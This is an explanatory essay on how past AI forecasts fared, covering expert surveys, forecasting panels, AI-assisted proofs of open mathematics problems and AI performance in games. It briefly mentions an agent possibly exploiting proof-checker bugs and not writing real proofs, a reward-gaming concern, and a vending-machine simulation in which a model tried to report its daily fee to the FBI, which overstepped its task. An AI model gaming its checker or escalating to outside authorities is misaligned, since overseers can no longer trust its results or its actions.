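LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 2018 for his work on neural networks. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to found AMI Labs because he considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

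Some of his earlier claims have failed. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year. In 2023 he argued that errors would ruin long answers. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each word, the chance that all *n* words are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 5,000-word answer would be entirely right less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but current models reread their work, run their programs and fix what fails, which is how they finish tasks that take a person days.

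LeCun's current claims concern the physical world. In 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks he made in Seoul in October, he grants that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics. But he points out, still correctly, that nobody has built a robot that can do tasks without being trained for them, or a "level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. Self-driving cars have improved greatly, and Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers, but today's services run only in areas their operators have chosen.

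*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) describes a calculation LeCun uses to support the argument. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about three bytes each. That comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. By this count, a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, and LeCun concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI.

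Counting bytes is a poor way to compare visual data with text, because what a child sees changes little from one second to the next and text is far less repetitive. People born blind receive no visual data and still develop human intelligence. LeCun's conclusion about text also applies less and less to the systems people use, because developers now train models on images and video and let them learn by acting. He could be right about text and still be wrong about how soon AI will surpass people.

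Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and needed to be combined with symbolic methods, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. That year he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do by then, and said he would lose if it managed any three:

| Marcus's task | How it stands in December 2026 |
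|---|---|
| Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check | AI now does this for research-level proofs |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI writes programs of this length, but not reliably without bugs |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, characters and motives | Largely done, with room to dispute "reliably" |
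| Watch a film and explain what is going on | Partly done |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not done |

Marcus has not lost yet, but three years remain, and the kitchen task is the only one that AI looks unlikely to manage by then. AI has kept improving since he said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He has a better claim to be right about symbolic methods, because an AI agent that runs a program or a proof checker combines a neural network with explicit rules.

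Erdil's and LeCun's remaining objections are mostly about the physical world. They matter a great deal for Erdil's forecast of full automation, which includes cooking and driving. They matter less for the forecast that AI will surpass people at logic, strategy and creativity, unless LeCun is right that good reasoning about causes depends on experience of the physical world. There would be strong evidence against his claim if a model trained mainly on language could control a robot well enough to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, with no training for that robot or kitchen.

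## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. One way to choose among forecasters is to check how earlier predictions turned out, but few of the predicted dates for AGI have passed. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Predictions of smaller steps, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, are easier to check. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, while cautious forecasts about jobs and economic output have held up so far.

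### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2006, people at a conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never." Müller and Bostrom published these votes alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of the 549 people they contacted answered. The median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, on the survey's looser definition, was 2040. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). This may have made the median earlier, since people who attend such conferences presumably think AGI is worth working on. But the most-cited AI researchers who replied had a median of 2050, only ten years later.

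The research group AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of people with recent papers at leading AI conferences and journals. It uses the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

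According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organizers of the largest round emailed about 18,500 researchers, offered $50 for taking part, and heard from 2,778 of them, or 15%. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts summed up the next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the words "sooner than we thought."

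These shifts don't prove that the earlier dates were wrong. Researchers can overreact to a good year, and they have sometimes moved their forecasts later. Of 18 milestones in the 2016 survey, respondents in the later rounds put 15 further off than the first group had. Müller and Bostrom mention an old pattern of people predicting human-level AI in about 25 years, whenever they are asked, and in 2023 the HLMI date was 24 years away. Forecasters on the public website Metaculus have not followed that pattern. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), their median date for the first general AI was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, so the expected wait fell from 33 years to eight.

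### Why two similar questions gave answers 69 years apart

The 2023 survey's two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2047, they should be able to do every occupation well before 2116. Grace and colleagues asked the two questions of different people, so no respondent had to make both answers consistent. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

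The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ by 69 years. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

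*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations was already present in the raw answers. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For a 50% chance, their median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. The other half were asked for the probability by a fixed date. For 20 years ahead, their median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts for every milestone. For HLMI, it put a 50% chance 34 years away, twice as far as asking for years did.

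AI Impacts' way of combining the answers can distort them. It fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Averaging the curves can also mislead. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so the combined median is 2047, even though that is neither person's own median.

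Adamczewski found that the curve fitting makes little difference to the combined result, while the method of averaging and the choice of question matter much more. When he merged the two questions and used the median probability for each year instead of the average, he got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

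The 2047 date has circulated far more widely than 2116, but people who give such different answers to nearly equivalent questions have probably not settled on a date. The surveys are better evidence of a shift toward earlier expectations than of any particular date, because AI Impacts asked the same questions each time.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) therefore also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute sends them new questions every month and plans to continue through 2028.

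The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slower progress where they differed. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues note that the vast majority of these forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

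The LEAP survey asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, where "rapid" meant AI that could write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any software engineer. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, an error titotal described in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

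In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' median to the late 2050s.

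Panelists also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

### Where forecasters were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters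 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters' skill at predicting geopolitics evidently did not carry over to predicting AI. AI systems have since probably caught up with them at forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But superforecasters don't underestimate every technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to be much more widespread than they turned out to be.

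In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed more recent predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast was also too low. As a LEAP panelist in 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

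Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he thought it might return to its older pace, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 32% after another year and a half. A forecaster who instead adds two points every six months will predict only 10%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but by then the benchmark is nearly saturated.

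The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. A median of 2054 allows for some chance of an earlier date, so a single early success could be bad luck for the forecasters. But by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which made bad luck a much weaker explanation.

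Experts also underestimated progress in coding, though the data are weaker. In late 2025 the median expert on LEAP predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five.

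Many of the missed forecasts have the same cause, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. Anyone who expected the 2024 speedup to fade was wrong about several benchmarks at once. But forecasters in 2022 also underestimated progress, and they made their predictions before that speedup.

Some people did predict AI progress well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored them:

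| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
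| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters found the survey mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. This made the FrontierMath question easier for anyone who answered afterward.

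Within this group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the results do not support the idea that people who expect AGI soon understand AI best. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear connection with people's views about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagreed largely because they had different views of how much benchmarks mean.

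### Predictions that were too fast

Company leaders have made most of the predictions that turned out to be too early. In March 2025, Amodei made his best-known one, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*).

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged, seven months later, that the first part of Amodei's prediction had not come true, even when taken to be about Anthropic alone. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Boris Cherny put the share of code at the company that AI had written at "pretty much 100%." Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post from the prediction's first anniversary, considers it plausible that AI was generating 90% of new code everywhere. Amodei's date for the 90%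 was therefore several months too early, but his date for the rest was roughly right if the claim covers only Anthropic. These percentages measure only who wrote the code. Engineers still had to decide what to build and check that it worked, which Narayanan considers the larger part of the job.

Other predictions were wrong. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk's December 2024 statement that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which leaves about a year for that to come true.

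Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it to take between six and 18. Amodei's 90% prediction fits this rule, since Anthropic reached that figure within about ten months. If the same multiplier applied to longer predictions, AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything, which was predicted in January 2025 to be almost three years away, could take almost nine years and arrive as late as 2033. But nobody has tested the rule over such long periods, and AGI may be harder to predict than the spread of a coding tool.

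### Jobs and economic output

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and none have appeared. Use of AI has grown a little faster than they thought. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue has grown much faster. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, whose scenario many people considered extreme, underestimated revenue growth. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Still, $100 billion is only a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year.

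Forecasters who underestimated AI progress on benchmarks should raise their forecasts for benchmarks, and probably for revenue. The same correction may not apply to jobs or GDP, which also depend on how quickly people and businesses change what they do.

But the success of cautious economic forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears. Economies change little in most years, so a forecast of little change is usually right. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. People who think AGI may come soon also predicted little change at first. Todd wrote in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while." A stable labor market in 2026 therefore does little to show which side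 is right about 2030.

LEAP's experts expect economic effects to stay moderate even if AI advances quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the summer of 2026, the median expert expected that if AI makes rapid progress by 2030, advanced economies will be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. These forecasts can't be checked until 2050, but a 2025 forecast about jobs can be checked in 2030. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

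## Logic: mathematics and other checkable reasoning

Forecasters misjudged mathematics more than any other subject, and AI has its strongest claim to outperform people there. One reason is that much of the work is checkable. A program can mark a numerical answer in a fraction of a second, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts.

### Training on checkable answers

This kind of training is reinforcement learning on many problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning, and a program grades the results.

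*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. (The full method also rescales these numbers.) A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than another success on an easy one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

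A model can learn to reason without being shown how, if a program checks its final answers and rewards the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained this way learned to recheck its work and to drop an approach that was failing. But a program that checks only the final number will also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach it, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check.

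Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, deals with both problems. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a person writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and shows that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). Lean then checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A small program called the kernel determines whether the proof is accepted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running important proofs through several other checkers, because a bug in one probably won't be in another.

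An AI agent can use Lean both in training and while it works. It splits a theorem into smaller claims, writes a proof of one of them, runs Lean and reads any error message. If Lean rejects the proof, the agent repairs it or tries another route. If Lean accepts it, the agent and any others on the project can build on the claim. This keeps errors from piling up. Without such checks, a proof of 17 million lines, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an uncaught error, would have only about a 1 in 24 million chance of being sound.

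### From competition problems to open ones

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary English and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. Five students had perfect scores. According to the Lean project's own history, Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold that month and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both using Lean.

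Those problems were meant for gifted teenagers to solve in a few hours. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is much harder. Epoch asks mathematicians for original, unpublished problems with definite answers that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Even so, the best models had reached 94% by September 2026.

The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights, but there was hardly any. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

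### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, proves that it can. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so it set an internal model to work on all the open ones. The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI claims that 10,000 agents worked on the problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

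People had already worked out much of the strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing a way to make a fluid blow up by applying a specially designed outside force. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies each new set of ripples until that set dominates the flow just before the blowup. On September 7 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this approach and a great deal of AI help to prove blowup for fluids without friction. OpenAI's proof followed within a day. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began only after word of his and Alpöge's progress had reached the company.

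OpenAI also solved an easier version of the problem than most specialists had in mind. The official problem allows an outside force, but the specialists wanted the fluid to blow up without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force. This was a fair criticism of the September result, but it soon stopped applying to AI-assisted mathematics in general. On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, released a proof for the unforced equations, with a Lean version. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes one of the routes experts had expected, in which a computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller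 scales, and a rigorous argument turns it into an exact one.

### Hundreds of results, then the Riemann hypothesis

In early October, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems at once. Williams puts the number at 706, while a Quanta Magazine article summarized by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* puts it at 377, most of them from a single prompt. Mathematicians had posed the problems, but they did little of the work of solving most of them.

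The Riemann hypothesis needed much more human guidance. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for counting them is off by no more than about 1.1 million. In August 2026 Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself, according to Howlett in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, which also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of the claim to a family of similar functions.

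*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right place in number theory to try it. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is based on an older argument by Sergei Stepanov that relies on counting the same zero many times, but there is no obvious way to do that with whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations, called theta lifts, whose length is the square root of the range of numbers under study. For primes up to a million, that would be about 1,000 links.

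Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, accepts the proof but argues that current AI could not have found it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. OpenAI's experience supports his argument. Its agents tried every open Millennium problem in September, and the company announced a solution to only one. But the October release shows that many lesser problems no longer need such guidance, and the same could become true of harder ones.

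Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of Lean, which volunteers checked within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they did:

1. They confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined the wording.
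2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical. This rules out a proof that succeeds by quietly changing a definition.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

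The last step matters more than it used to, because in 2026 AI became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who created one of the two proven checkers, says he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it.

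### Do the models reason or match patterns?

The best-known argument that models don't really reason is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzles that they could make larger or smaller. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

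The models handled moderately large puzzles better than ordinary language models did, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, their reasoning got shorter, even though they had room to write more. Telling them the method for solving the puzzle barely helped. Someone who understood the method should be able to keep following it, so the Apple team took the failures as evidence of a basic limit.

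In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author, replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, and that writing out every move for a large tower would exceed the models' output limits. When he asked the models for a short program that would produce the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one. Lawsen is plainly right about the unsolvable puzzles, but the output limits explain only part of the result, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves fit within the limits.

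A later experiment suggests that small slips caused much of the trouble. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a small model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. With this method, the model solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The result shows that a long chain of steps need not fail if something catches the errors along the way. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution alone, because the researchers supplied the method and divided up the work. Today's agents do much of the dividing and checking themselves, and they can write a program that solves the puzzle in a few lines.

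The results of 2026 disprove the stronger claim that models only repeat solutions from their training text, because nobody had written those solutions before. A weaker version is still plausible, since much of the new work combines or extends existing ideas, such as Stepanov's argument or Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's program. Most human mathematics does the same, so this is a reason to doubt that AI invents whole new approaches, but not to doubt that it reasons. Success on problems with a checker is also weaker evidence of how well AI handles problems where nothing catches the errors. Williams suggests that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

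### What remains for mathematicians

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that an answer is not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people see why a theorem is true and use its ideas elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding it, but AI can now produce the first without the second. An accompanying paper doesn't always explain the proof that was checked. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to its Lean proof. The theorem still holds, but the Lean check does not verify the written explanation.

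Tao shares much of this concern. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the problem was valuable mostly for what mathematicians would learn by solving it. In his November post, Tao ranked that month's results by how well people had "digested" them. He put the proof of blowup for frictionless fluids without an outside force first, because Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had produced a version people can read, with heavy AI assistance. He put the Riemann proof last.

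That first example also shows why explanation may not stay a human job. A model that helps write a readable proof of one theorem could help with the next, and mathematicians can ask it about any step they don't follow. To encourage this kind of use, Tao (2026) invited people in October, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, to use AI to explore arguments against Landau–Siegel zeros, which are possible exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The aim was to improve human understanding rather than replace it.

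De Toffoli and Duede also say that mathematicians do much more than solve problems. They choose questions, invent concepts, build theories that connect distant subjects, and teach. These tasks mostly require judgment, and it may take decades to learn whether a new definition is useful. This gives people an advantage for now, but it may not last. In March, Tao told Patel that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable partly because proving it would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing types. Mathematicians have only begun to find out whether Alpöge and Claude's proof contains either.

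## Strategy: games, prediction and open-ended judgment

Strategic decisions vary in how long it takes to learn whether they were good, from less than a day for a chess game to what may be decades for a new mathematical definition. AI does best where results come quickly and nobody disputes them. It beats everyone at chess and Go and roughly ties with the best human forecasters. But it still does worse than competent professionals at much of the work that only an expert can assess.

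### Games

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Engineers and grandmasters had written its rules for judging a position, and its hardware examined about 200 million positions a second. That approach failed at Go, which has far more possible moves and no simple way to tell who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions from human games and then from games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

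Self-play works well for the same reason that developers train models on mathematics problems the models solve only some of the time. A program that always won or always lost would learn little, but one that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games against an opponent that improves as fast as it does.

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players can't see one another's cards. Anyone who bets high only with good cards soon becomes easy to beat, so a poker program has to learn how often to bluff. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus learned this by playing against itself. After each practice hand, it worked out how much more it would have won with the choices it had passed up, then made the better ones more often. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of the strategies used during practice approaches one that no opponent can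 beat in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose randomly, with each move equally likely. In 2017 Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker.

Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players compete to conquer Europe and spend much of the game privately making alliances that nobody has to honor. A program trained only on self-play can develop habits that work with copies of itself but not with people. Meta's Cicero therefore combined a planning program with a model of how humans play and a language model trained on messages from human games. In 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one, a strong result but not a superhuman one.

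Each of these programs was built for a single game. General-purpose models were poor at chess, but they have become much better at games they weren't built to play. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goals of small video games by trial and error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, points out that Astra used an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while OpenAI's chart compares it with older models tested under less favorable conditions. The chart therefore exaggerates the improvement, though the score may be a fair guide to how Astra performs in products that keep its reasoning. The team behind the benchmark called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

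Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and meets different enemies on each attempt. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling to winning more than 90% of attempts within six months. That was at the game's base difficulty, so it shows competent play rather than mastery.

Running a simulated business is closer to everyday strategy. In 2025 the company Andon Labs had several models each run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that collapsed, often after it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. In one run, a model tried to report the daily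 fee to the FBI as a crime. Newer models are much steadier, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a revised version with about $8,000. Even so, the simulation has a bank balance to use as a score, and its customers follow rules that a programmer wrote.

### Predicting real events

Forecasters get slower feedback than game players. A question about an election may take months to resolve, and a single result reveals little about whether 70% was a good forecast. But most questions eventually resolve, and a contest with enough of them can show who forecasts better.

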